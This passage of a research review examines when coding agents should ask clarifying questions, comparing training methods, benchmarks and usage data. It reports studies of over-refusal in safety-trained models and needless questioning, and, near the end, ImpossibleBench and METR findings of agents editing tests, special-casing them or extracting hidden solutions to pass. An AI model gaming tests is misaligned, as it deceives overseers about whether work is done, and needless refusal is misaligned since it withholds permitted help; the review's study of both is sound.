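Wu and colleagues' ClarifyCoder uses supervised fine-tuning on existing programming datasets, supplemented with synthetic problems that need clarification. The model learns by imitation to ask a question when a problem has a gap and to write code when it doesn't. For `incr_list`, the complete version might contain "incremented by 1" and be paired with a solution, while the altered version contains "incremented by a number" and is paired with a question about the amount.

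The complete problems are the only part of this training that discourages needless questions. Suppose that among the training prompts that look alike to the model, a share $q$ have a question as the example response. If the model asks with probability $s$, its average training loss on that decision is

$$L(s) = -q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest when $s=q$. The model therefore learns how often its examples contain a question, whatever a needless question costs the user. If it always makes the more probable choice, it asks when $q$ is above 0.5. With a penalty of 1 and a pass rate of 0.8, the two-sided reward put the threshold at 0.64.

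Developers can move the supervised threshold by giving question examples a different weight from code examples. With a weight of $w$, the model asks when $wq > 1-q$, and this matches the break-even probability if

$$w = \frac{a+d}{c+m}.$$

In the same example, $w$ is about 0.56, so each question should count a little more than half as much as each solution. A developer using imitation can therefore aim for the same balance of errors as with a reward, but still has to decide how bad each error is.

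Changing the mix of examples has a similar effect. Suppose a phrase is twice as common in underspecified tasks as in complete ones. In an even mix, 67% of the prompts with that phrase need a question, so the model asks. With nine complete tasks for each underspecified one, the share is 18% and the model writes code. With no complete tasks, it is 100% and the model always asks. Changing the mix reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the model has to get better at recognising gaps to reduce both.

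Imitation has an advantage over reinforcement learning when a model almost never asks. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the model's probability of asking, adapted from Che and colleagues' analysis of answering, and let $q$ be the fraction of the time it should ask. The supervised push toward asking is then $q-\sigma(v)$, which is 0.499 for a model that asks one time in a thousand but should ask half the time. With reinforcement learning, the push for the same model is the difference in average reward between asking and not asking, multiplied by about 0.001. Supervised examples can therefore teach a response that the model would rarely produce by itself, which is why *Abstain-R1* and Judge-Then-Solve use them before reinforcement learning.

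Imitation training does not test whether a question helps. Wu and colleagues' trained model asked about the wrong detail in the HumanEval example. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, most of CLARITI's improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

More imitation can also harm ordinary performance, as it did on *Abstain-R1*'s answerable questions.

### Separating the decision from the question

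*Curiosity by Design* (2025) trains two models on separate datasets. A classifier first checks whether a coding request is clear. If it is, the assistant writes the code immediately. If not, a fine-tuned language model writes a clarifying question, and the assistant writes the code after the user replies.

The classifier uses requests labelled as clear to learn when not to ask. If its probabilities are accurate, the developer can change the threshold later without retraining either model, for example by raising it from 0.5 to 0.64 when users complain about interruptions. Elkan gave similar advice.

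The classifier assesses the request before any work begins, so this design, like Judge-Then-Solve, suits short, self-contained requests better than repository tasks.

Training can also account for what happens after a question. Fang and colleagues describe learning methods that simulate future turns of a conversation and use them to label which response is preferable. A needless question is then not preferred, because it doesn't improve the simulated conversation. This brings imitation closer to the value-of-information calculation, although the labels depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

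### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Developers teach models to refuse in much the same way as ClarifyCoder teaches them to ask. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns to associate refusing with cues in the queries' wording, which they call refusal triggers. Some of these cues are harmless, so the model also refuses harmless requests that contain them.

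*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". The request is about stopping a program, but its first words could also begin a request about killing a snake or a person. Strengthening safety training to catch more harmful prompts can also make a model refuse more harmless ones like this.

Researchers measure this over-refusal by testing models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), an early benchmark, also includes unsafe prompts. A model that refuses everything gets all the unsafe prompts right and all the harmless ones wrong.

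*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless queries. Similarly, correctly labelling which tasks are underspecified may not be enough to keep a code model from asking unnecessary questions.

The wording of the example responses also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a safety response into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the problem. It finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Standard refusal phrases may make it easier for a model to learn to give a fixed response to surface cues.

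A stock phrase such as "Could you please clarify your request?" might cause the same problem, because it suits almost every underspecified task. A question about the increment in `incr_list` fits very few other tasks, so the model has to use the request to write it. This suggests that clarification datasets should contain specific questions, but the refusal experiments did not test that.

Some remedies for over-refusal change how the model is trained. *Revisiting Over-refusal* describes DCR, which adds a contrastive stage before safety training to help the model distinguish what it should refuse from what it should answer. Matched versions of `incr_list`, one that states the increment and one that omits it, could similarly help a model learn when to ask.

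Another remedy, SCANS, uses a direction associated with refusal to change the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Itai and colleagues found that the directions for different causes of abstention affect one another, so making a model refuse less this way might also make it ask less.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Some refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it doesn't know the answer to, rather than harmful ones. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, finds the questions a model answers incorrectly and trains it to respond to them with a phrase such as "I don't know". It also trains the model to give normal answers to the questions it got right, so that it learns when not to decline.

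The method in *R-Tuning* improved accuracy on the questions that the models chose to answer. This measure doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a model that answers only 10 questions out of 100 and gets them all right scores 100%, even if it could have answered 50 more. *R-Tuning* also tested the original models on the questions that the trained models chose to answer. The original models' accuracy was high, so the trained models were choosing mostly questions within their knowledge. That check doesn't show how many other questions they declined despite knowing the answers.

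*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) used a version of refusal training that replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the model's correctness score $\mu$ is below a threshold $\tau_\mu$. Models trained this way over-refused significantly.

One cause is what the paper calls a static conflict, in which questions that look similar to the model receive opposite labels. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the model answers one question about a minor battle correctly 48% of the time and a similar one 52% of the time. It is then trained to decline the first and answer the second. Because nothing visible in the questions explains the difference, the model may learn to decline both.

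*R-Tuning* tests each question only once, so its labels can be even noisier. A question the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being marked unknown.

The two versions of `incr_list` also look similar and have opposite labels, but here the difference is in the prompt, where only one version gives the amount, so the model can learn it. These labels also stay correct as the model improves. By contrast, a question marked as unknown for a small model may be easy for its successor, and training the successor on the old label would teach it to decline needlessly.

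The documents a model can consult also affect what it can answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) studied models that receive retrieved text with each question. One of its training methods adds this text to the training prompts and uses a refusal as the target only when the model still lacks the knowledge. The equivalent for coding agents would be to let them search the repository during training and use a question as the target only when the search can't supply the missing detail.

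### Why a question costs less than a refusal

Refusing and asking are both short responses that avoid the risk of a wrong solution. A model that learns such a response is safe for some prompts can start to overuse it, as Zhang and colleagues' search agents did.

A needless question does less harm than a needless refusal because the work can continue after it. If a model passes 80% of fully specified tasks, a needless refusal loses 0.8 in reward on average. A needless question with a penalty of 0.1 loses only 0.1, provided the model gets a reply and then writes the code. A tool for live conversation can therefore tolerate more needless questions than needless refusals.

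If the model's code changes after the user answers its question and now passes the tests, the question was probably useful. A refusal produces no reply and no code, so judging whether it was right requires a separate label.

This advantage disappears when nobody is available to reply. In an automated test pipeline that runs overnight, a question ends the attempt just as a refusal does. A benchmark that counts the two responses together would also hide the difference. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified infrastructure tasks, therefore sorts inaction into clarification, refusal, deferment and empty output.

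### A second agent that looks for missing information

A developer can also try to get better questions from a model without training it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) separate detecting missing information from coding. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised study, a main agent explores the repository and edits the code while an intent agent monitors the main agent's work history for signs that the task is underspecified. The system can then ask the user for the missing detail.

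For comparison, a single agent was instructed to check for missing information at every turn and to ask the user if it found any. In another setup, the agent was told in its prompt that the issue was incomplete and that it had to ask before doing anything else. The table gives the share of issues each setup resolved on an underspecified variant of SWE-bench Verified.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
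|---|---|---|
| Underspecified issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| One agent that decides whether to ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Agent required to ask | 70.4% | – |
| Full issue | 70.8% | 72.8% |

For Claude, the results with one agent and two differ by 8.2 percentage points, or 41 issues out of 500, which is unlikely to be chance. The 70.4% figure is less certain because sources disagree about what it measures. A summary of *Ask or Assume?* gives it for the agent that had to ask, while *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* gives it for the full issue. The 70.8% figure for the full issue comes from a description of *Ask or Assume?* written in the researchers' own voice.

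If the summary is right, the single agent's main weakness was deciding whether to ask. Once the prompt settled that question, the agent did about as well as it would have with the full issue. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) similarly has separate tests for whether agents detect missing information, ask targeted questions and use the replies.

The timing of the questions also suggests late detection. The single Claude agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in its runs, when it may already have built on a wrong assumption. The two-agent system asked 41.8% of its questions early, 43.4% in the middle and about 15% late.

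With Claude, the two-agent system asked about 344 of the 500 issues (68.8%). It resolved 76.9% of the issues it didn't ask about, while the agent that could not ask resolved 77.6%. The difference is about one issue, so the system lost very little by not asking.

The questions seem to have helped on the 344 issues where the two-agent system asked them. The published percentages imply that it resolved about 66% of those issues, compared with about 44% for the agent that asked no questions. This is good evidence that an untrained model can ask selectively. However, every issue came from an underspecified variant, so the result doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt a user whose request was complete.

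### What the second agent costs

The two-agent system asked an average of 3.06 questions on each issue where it asked anything, or about 1,050 in total. If the questions account for the whole improvement on those issues, the system resolved one extra issue for every 14 questions. If a resolved issue saves a user an hour, the questions save time overall as long as they take less than about four minutes each to answer, on average.

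The intent agent also adds computation. If it reads the history after every turn, a run of 50 turns needs up to 50 extra model calls, and the history gets longer each time. A model trained to ask doesn't need these calls. In a related argument for ClarifyCoder, Wu and colleagues say that the ability to recognise unclear requirements should be part of the model itself. But added software works with models the developer can't train, and the developer can change or remove it at any time.

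The intent agent has not been trained on when to stay silent, so it relies on its instructions and the model's existing judgment, which varies between models. Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.71 questions per task, but the system resolved the same share of issues as it did with Claude.

Fang and colleagues tested the design on the short programming problems in *ClarifyCodeBench*, in their comparison with *CONTRA*. The table gives the design's precision and recall for each model, next to those of a direct prompt.

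| Model | Precision: direct prompt | Precision: second agent | Recall: direct prompt | Recall: second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 41.8% | 37.3% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.3% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 20.3% |

With the second agent, every model found more of the gaps (higher recall), but a larger share of its questions were unhelpful (lower precision). The result may be weaker here because a short problem gives the second agent no long history of repository work to inspect.

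A written instruction is simpler to add than a second agent. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* suggests adding rules to `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions for coding agents, including a rule to ask the user when the codebase and documentation can't resolve an ambiguity. It also suggests separate settings for new projects, maintenance and automated pipelines, which would let developers vary how often the agent asks by project. The article does not test these suggestions.

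Other software avoids open-ended questions. Fang and colleagues describe TiCoder, which generates tests, gets the user's feedback on them and uses it to rank candidate programs. For `incr_list`, the user could confirm or reject a test that expects `[1, 2, 3]` to become `[2, 3, 4]`. They also describe SpecFix, which analyses how sampled programs behave and repairs the problem description without involving the user. That may help with confusing wording, but it cannot recover an increment that only the user knows.

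### Comparing the four approaches

None of these studies compares all four approaches on the same model and coding tasks. The closest comparison on code is by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who found that adding a reward for good questions worked much better than imitation alone. Every issue in the training data was underspecified, so the result doesn't show which method better prevents needless questions. Outside code, training on the four payoffs alone did only slightly better than a good prompt.

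Comparing success rates across studies is also misleading. Asking raised the success rate by 14.6 points in *Ask or Assume?* and by 14.4 points with CLARITI, closing about 91% and 75% of the gap between underspecified and full issues, respectively. But the studies used different coding agents, issues and ways of removing information, so the figures don't show that added software is better than a trained questioner.

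A fair test would apply each method to the same model, on a mix of complete and underspecified repository tasks. It would measure how often the model asks when the task is complete, how often it fails to ask when the task is underspecified, how many questions it asks, and how much computation each method uses.

| Approach | Data needed | Control over needless questions and guesses | Known failure | Evidence on code |
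|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided reward | Complete and underspecified tasks, with labels | Separate payoffs for each case, although GRPO's normalization can weaken their effect | Always asking or never asking | Weak: the closest experiment, PPP, charges for the user's effort instead of using a label |
| Supervised clarification training | Example questions for underspecified tasks and solutions for complete ones | The mix and weight of examples; a separate classifier adds an adjustable threshold | Asking from surface cues, or asking about the wrong detail | Limited: ClarifyCoder trains code models directly, but imitation alone barely helped CLARITI |
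| Refusal training | Refusals paired with harmful prompts or unknown questions, and normal answers to other prompts | The choice of harmless or known examples, and changes to internal activity after training | Refusing harmless or answerable prompts, even with correct labels | Indirect: the experiments are about safety and factual knowledge |
| Added software | No training data | Instructions, choice of model and limits on questions | Behaviour that varies between models, plus additional computation | Direct: two agents resolved 69.4% of underspecified issues, compared with 61.2% for one, but the test had no complete issues |

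## Measurements of current coding agents: too few questions and too many

Without special training, most coding agents ask too few questions, and some also ask when nothing is missing. The newest figures are from October 2026, when Fang and colleagues compared *CONTRA* with Claude Code and OpenHands, both running Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked only 6.3% of the key questions and OpenHands 8.4%, but OpenHands asked about complete problems far more often.

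Their precision and recall imply that OpenHands asked about 400 questions across 499 problems, and about 60 of them matched a gap. Claude Code asked about 200, and about 40 matched. Its 5% rate of asking questions on complete problems is weak evidence of good judgment, because it rarely asked questions at all. Stronger models did better with only a direct prompt but still missed most of the key questions.

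An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it assumed. To see whether Claude Code does this, Fang and colleagues ran it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on 40 small changes to Python repositories, half of them underspecified. Claude Code mentioned 70 decisions in its final replies. It identified what the request had left open in only 4.3% of these mentions, and in 2.9% it also gave both its choice and an alternative.

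In one demonstration, a user asked a coding agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Requests library. The agent reported that Brotli worked when available, but didn't mention that the package still accepted versions of a dependency that were too old to support it. The user had not said whether to raise the minimum version, and nothing in the reply would have prompted them to decide.

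### How many questions models ask

*ClarifyCodeBench*, published in July 2026, reports how many questions six slightly older models asked. Fang and colleagues told each model to ask one question at a time if the problem was ambiguous, and otherwise to write code. The problems lacked 1.65 facts on average, so a perfect model would average about 1.65 questions per problem.

| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | Passed after any questions | Passed with the complete statement |
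|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% | 47.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that asked more questions than necessary, but it scored no higher than DeepSeek on TKQR, a metric that rewards asking key questions early. An agent can therefore ask too many questions and still miss important ones.

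GPT-5, the best coding model in the table, asked fewer than half the questions it needed. Across the seven rows, the correlation between passing complete problems and TKQR is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Reasoning before answering slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on complete problems but didn't make it ask more questions.

Fang and colleagues also conclude that models struggle especially when several facts are missing. DeepSeek found the gap in 30% of problems with one gap, while the best result for finding both gaps in a problem was 8%. But a model that finds each gap 30% of the time, independently of the other, would find both only 9% of the time, so the low rate could occur even if having two gaps made neither harder to find.

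The kind of missing rule made a larger difference. Three of the five models tested without reasoning asked about every missing rule for numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places. But no model asked about more than 17% of the missing rules for collections, such as what makes an element "active".

### The same model in different agents

The software around a model can also affect how often it asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, published in May 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested four agents on tasks from *HiL-Bench*, each of which lacks several necessary facts:

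- Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7
- Codex with GPT-5.5
- Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview
- OpenCode with GLM 5.1

The first three have built-in tools for asking the user questions, and the researchers added such a tool to OpenCode. By default, none of the agents used these tools much. Codex asked an average of 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7.3% of the tasks within three attempts. Claude Code solved about 3%. Agents given all the facts at the start solve 80–90%.

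Trinh and colleagues partly blame the agents' built-in instructions, which sometimes discourage or prevent questions after planning. Such instructions suit repository work poorly because many gaps appear only during implementation. The software running GPT-5.5 also affected when it asked questions. It tended to ask early in SWE-agent, a research tool, but spent more time exploring the repository first in Codex.

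*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) found similarly large differences between three agents based on GPT-5. Over a conversation, the open-source coding tool Aider recovered 40% of the missing technical requirements, another agent recovered 75%, and a setup called GPT5-Coder recovered 95%.

*ClarEval* contains 750 short problems, each altered in three ways. One version omits the goal, another omits technical requirements, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. For `incr_list`, these might be requests for a function that takes a list, one that increments the elements by an unstated amount, and one that "bumps up" the elements.

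Vague terms caused the most trouble, as they did in *LHAW*. When GPT-4o wrote code without asking questions, it passed 6.7% of the problems with vague terms, 9.8% of those without a goal and 10.4% of those without technical requirements.

GPT-4o passed 89% of the *ClarEval* problems once it had the missing information, so its alterations removed far more than those in *ClarifyCodeBench*. The prompt also encouraged agents to clarify. Both differences probably help explain why all eleven agents covered at least 77% of the key intents in their first reply. That figure doesn't measure how often they would notice a small gap without encouragement.

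### Counting turns instead of questions

*ClarEval* measures efficiency by the average number of turns an agent takes to resolve each missing requirement. GPT5-Coder took 1.49 turns, Claude Opus 4.1 took 1.90 and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40. Requirements that the agent never resolves don't count toward the average, so an agent can get a good score by resolving one easy requirement and ignoring the rest. CodeLlama-70B averaged 1.60 turns but recovered only 39% of the requirements.

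Li and colleagues address this with a second measure, efficiency-adjusted recall:

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in R}\frac{1}{\log_2(t_p+1)}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of missing requirements, $R$ is the set that the agent resolves, and $t_p$ is the turn in which it resolves requirement $p$. If two requirements are missing, an agent scores 1 for resolving both in the first turn, 0.82 for resolving one in the first turn and the other in the second, and 0.5 for resolving only one, in the first turn. GPT5-Coder scored highest, at about 0.72, while CodeLlama scored about 0.28.

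Neither measure counts the questions within a turn. An agent that sends 20 questions at once, including the two that matter, gets a perfect score, even though the user has to read all 20. *ClarEval* also has no complete problems, so it can't measure how often an agent asks questions when nothing is missing.

The paper concludes that agents that code well often question users inefficiently, but its main table doesn't include the agents' coding scores. The 0.32 correlation it reports is between clarifying in a first reply and clarifying over a conversation. *ClarifyCodeBench* is therefore better evidence that coding and clarifying are separate skills.

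### What agents gained when they had to ask

The separate tests in *Ambig-SWE* use versions of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues that GPT-4o shortened by removing details. Another copy of GPT-4o acts as the user and has the full issue and the locations of the files to change. When asked about anything else, it replies that it doesn't know.

To test how well agents use replies, the researchers gave them shortened issues and required them to ask questions. They compared the results with runs on the shortened issues without questions and runs on the full issues. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its success rate on full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 achieved up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-V2 achieved 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54%.

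These percentages give the success rate with questions as a share of the success rate on full issues. They are not the share of the loss that the questions recovered, although *Ambig-SWE* describes the 80% figure that way in one of its summaries. Suppose a model solves 50% of full issues, 30% of shortened ones without questions and 40% with questions. It has reached 80% of its success rate on full issues, but the questions have recovered only half of the 20 percentage points it lost.

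Relative to each model's success rate on full issues, Haiku gained about as much from asking as Sonnet 3.5, although it was weaker at coding. This is further evidence that coding ability alone doesn't determine how well a model uses a conversation.

Asking more questions didn't necessarily yield more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03, but by one measure they obtained almost the same amount of information. Sonnet usually explored the repository first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately, even about details that were in the code. DeepSeek-V2's questions were often so specific to the implementation that the user couldn't answer them.

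### Prompts that encourage questions

*Ambig-SWE* tested detection separately by giving agents either the full or the shortened issue and letting them decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one told them to check that they had all the information they needed, and a strong one told them that questions were critical to success. In the table, "needless" is the share of full issues on which the agent asked, and "missed" is the share of shortened issues on which it didn't.

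| Model | Neutral: needless, missed | Moderate: needless, missed | Strong: needless, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8%, 44% | 10%, 42% | 3%, 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0%, 81% | 24%, 9% | 36%, 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0%, 97% | 2%, 90% | 6%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30%, 31% | 8%, 83% | 4%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46%, 57% | 95%, 9% | 93%, 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

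The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better at choosing when to ask, reducing both errors. Encouragement only made Llama ask more often. With the strong prompt, it asked questions on 94% of the shortened issues and 93% of the full ones, so it barely distinguished between them. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged it more. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it had asked many questions when required to.

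Whether a prompt helps depends on how many tasks are underspecified. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, switching from the neutral prompt to the moderate one added needless questions on 24% of full issues and removed missed gaps on 72% of shortened ones. If full and shortened issues are equally common, the switch is worthwhile unless a needless question is more than three times as bad as a missed gap. If nine in ten issues are full, the switch is worthwhile only when a needless question is less than a third as bad as a missed gap.

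Two features of the test limit these results. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the repository for longer before asking would appear not to have noticed the missing information. The shortened issues also looked very different from the full ones. GPT-4o's rewrites contained fewer code snippets and error messages than real underspecified issues, so an agent could have learned little more than to ask when an issue was short and vague.

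Newer agents also differ in how they respond to instructions. Trinh and colleagues told Codex that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, and gave it an extra question tool. Codex then asked an average of 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and solved 53.3% of tasks, up from 7.3%. Under similar instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions and solved 12% of tasks, and it solved 15% with the instructions that worked best for it.

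Claude Code responded more to a rule that barred it from using indirect evidence in the codebase to settle a gap. This rule helps on *HiL-Bench*, where the answers are never in the repository, but it could cause many needless questions in ordinary work. For example, an agent working on `incr_list` would have to ask for the increment even if the calling code made it obvious. The experiment included no fully specified tasks, so it could not measure how often the rule leads to needless questions.

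### Fixed answer keys and cooperative users

These benchmarks can identify a missed question only by comparing the agent's questions with a list written in advance, and the list can be wrong. For example, one *ClarifyCodeBench* problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying the stack always has a card to remove. A model can work this out from the two numbers, so it has no reason to ask.

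Another problem is to find a shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted an example in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA". A model then wrote code that produces "ABCCBA", and Fang and colleagues attribute the error to the missing example. But the word "shortest" was still in the problem statement, so the model had failed to follow the instructions it was given. Some of the apparent failures to abstain on this benchmark may therefore be ordinary coding errors.

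A fixed list can also penalize good questions. If a model asks about something that isn't on the list, the simulated user replies that it isn't ambiguous. The question counts as unnecessary even if a real developer would have wanted to discuss it, and the reply may make the model less likely to ask again.

The same benchmark's score for the number of questions has a different problem. Optimal round adherence (ORA) is defined as

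$$\text{ORA} = \exp\left(-\frac{(n-K)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma \approx 0.425K,$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds in which the model asks a question and $K$ is the number of key questions plus one. The extra one stands for the final round, in which the model writes code, but $n$ doesn't include that round. On a problem with one gap, asking one question therefore scores 0.5, while asking two scores 1. The published scores fit this reading, because Qwen3-235B's average of 0.13 is too low for the final round to have counted. For this reason, the plain question counts are more informative than ORA.

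Simulated users are also easier to work with than real ones. They reply at once, stay on topic and never lose patience. They don't misremember the requirements or change their minds after seeing the code. A benchmark that uses them measures how much an agent can gain from asking under good conditions, but not how willing a developer would be to keep answering its questions.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

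Some tasks contain conflicting information. *ImpossibleBench* modifies existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For `incr_list`, the instructions might say to add 1 to each element while a test expects `[1, 2, 3]` to become `[2, 3, 5]`. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any solution that passed violated the instructions. They call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

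On repository tasks with one altered test result, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. When the tests also contradicted each other, it cheated 54% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for them or changed how Python compares values. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised that a test was wrong, reversed the test's condition and reported the change, although it was told to stop and explain the problem.

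Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on short problems than on repository tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short problems under a loose prompt and on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On repository tasks, it cheated on 66% under a looser prompt and on 54% under the stricter kind.

The repository agents, however, had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after each failed submission. When they could end the run by requesting human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly, which may partly reflect needless requests for help.

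This is good evidence that some agents will report a conflict if they have a clear way to do so. It doesn't measure asking directly, because the agents didn't get a reply and then continue working. Part of the reduction could also come from runs ending earlier, which left the agents fewer attempts at passing the tests.

More capable models still exploit tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly available model it had tested. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR used its own software tasks, so the result isn't comparable with the *ImpossibleBench* rates. It also doesn't show whether an option to stop would have reduced the cheating.

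### Questions and interruptions in real use

Usage records avoid the problem of simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

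These rates seem high compared with the benchmark results, but many of the stops were unrelated to missing requirements. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
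| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the same mix of reasons for stopping applies to the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only about 2% of turns on those tasks. The true share could be higher, because some stops to offer a choice between approaches would also count as asking about missing requirements.

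Interruptions are a rough sign of questions the agent should have asked. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This category mixes gaps in the request with mistakes by the agent, and only the gaps would have justified a question. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns and new users 5%, but experienced users also more often let the agent act without approving each step. A higher interruption rate can therefore reflect a different way of supervising rather than worse work by the agent.

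The records don't show which questions were necessary. If the agent asks a question and the user tells it to add 1, the log doesn't show whether it would have added 1 anyway. If it guesses 1 correctly without asking, the log doesn't show that the request was underspecified. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing code, may affect the rates. A company could learn more by randomly withholding some questions and comparing how often users later correct the work with and without them.

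### What a question costs the developer

None of these studies measures the time or concentration that developers lose when an agent interrupts them. Fang and colleagues leave the effect of clarification on developer effort to future work. The closest evidence is the user study of the PPP agent, but the researchers collected ratings and comments and did not time the interruptions.

How much a question inconveniences the developer probably depends on when the agent asks it. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the developer is often still watching. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. A question 40 minutes into such a run may interrupt a developer who has moved on to other work, or it may go unanswered until they return. Asking the same question at the start would inconvenience them much less.

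Precision roughly indicates how many questions a user must answer for each gap found. In the *ClarifyCodeBench* tests, GPT-5.5 with a direct prompt asked 1.7 questions for each gap it found, Claude Code with Qwen3.8-27B asked 4.8, and OpenHands asked 7.0. If each reply takes two minutes, the user spends about 3 minutes per gap with GPT-5.5, 10 with Claude Code and 14 with OpenHands. If a wrong guess takes 12 minutes to find and fix, answering OpenHands's questions takes more time than it saves.

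About 84% of the problems in those tests were underspecified. If fully specified tasks are more common in a developer's work than in the tests, the agents will ask more needless questions for each gap they find.
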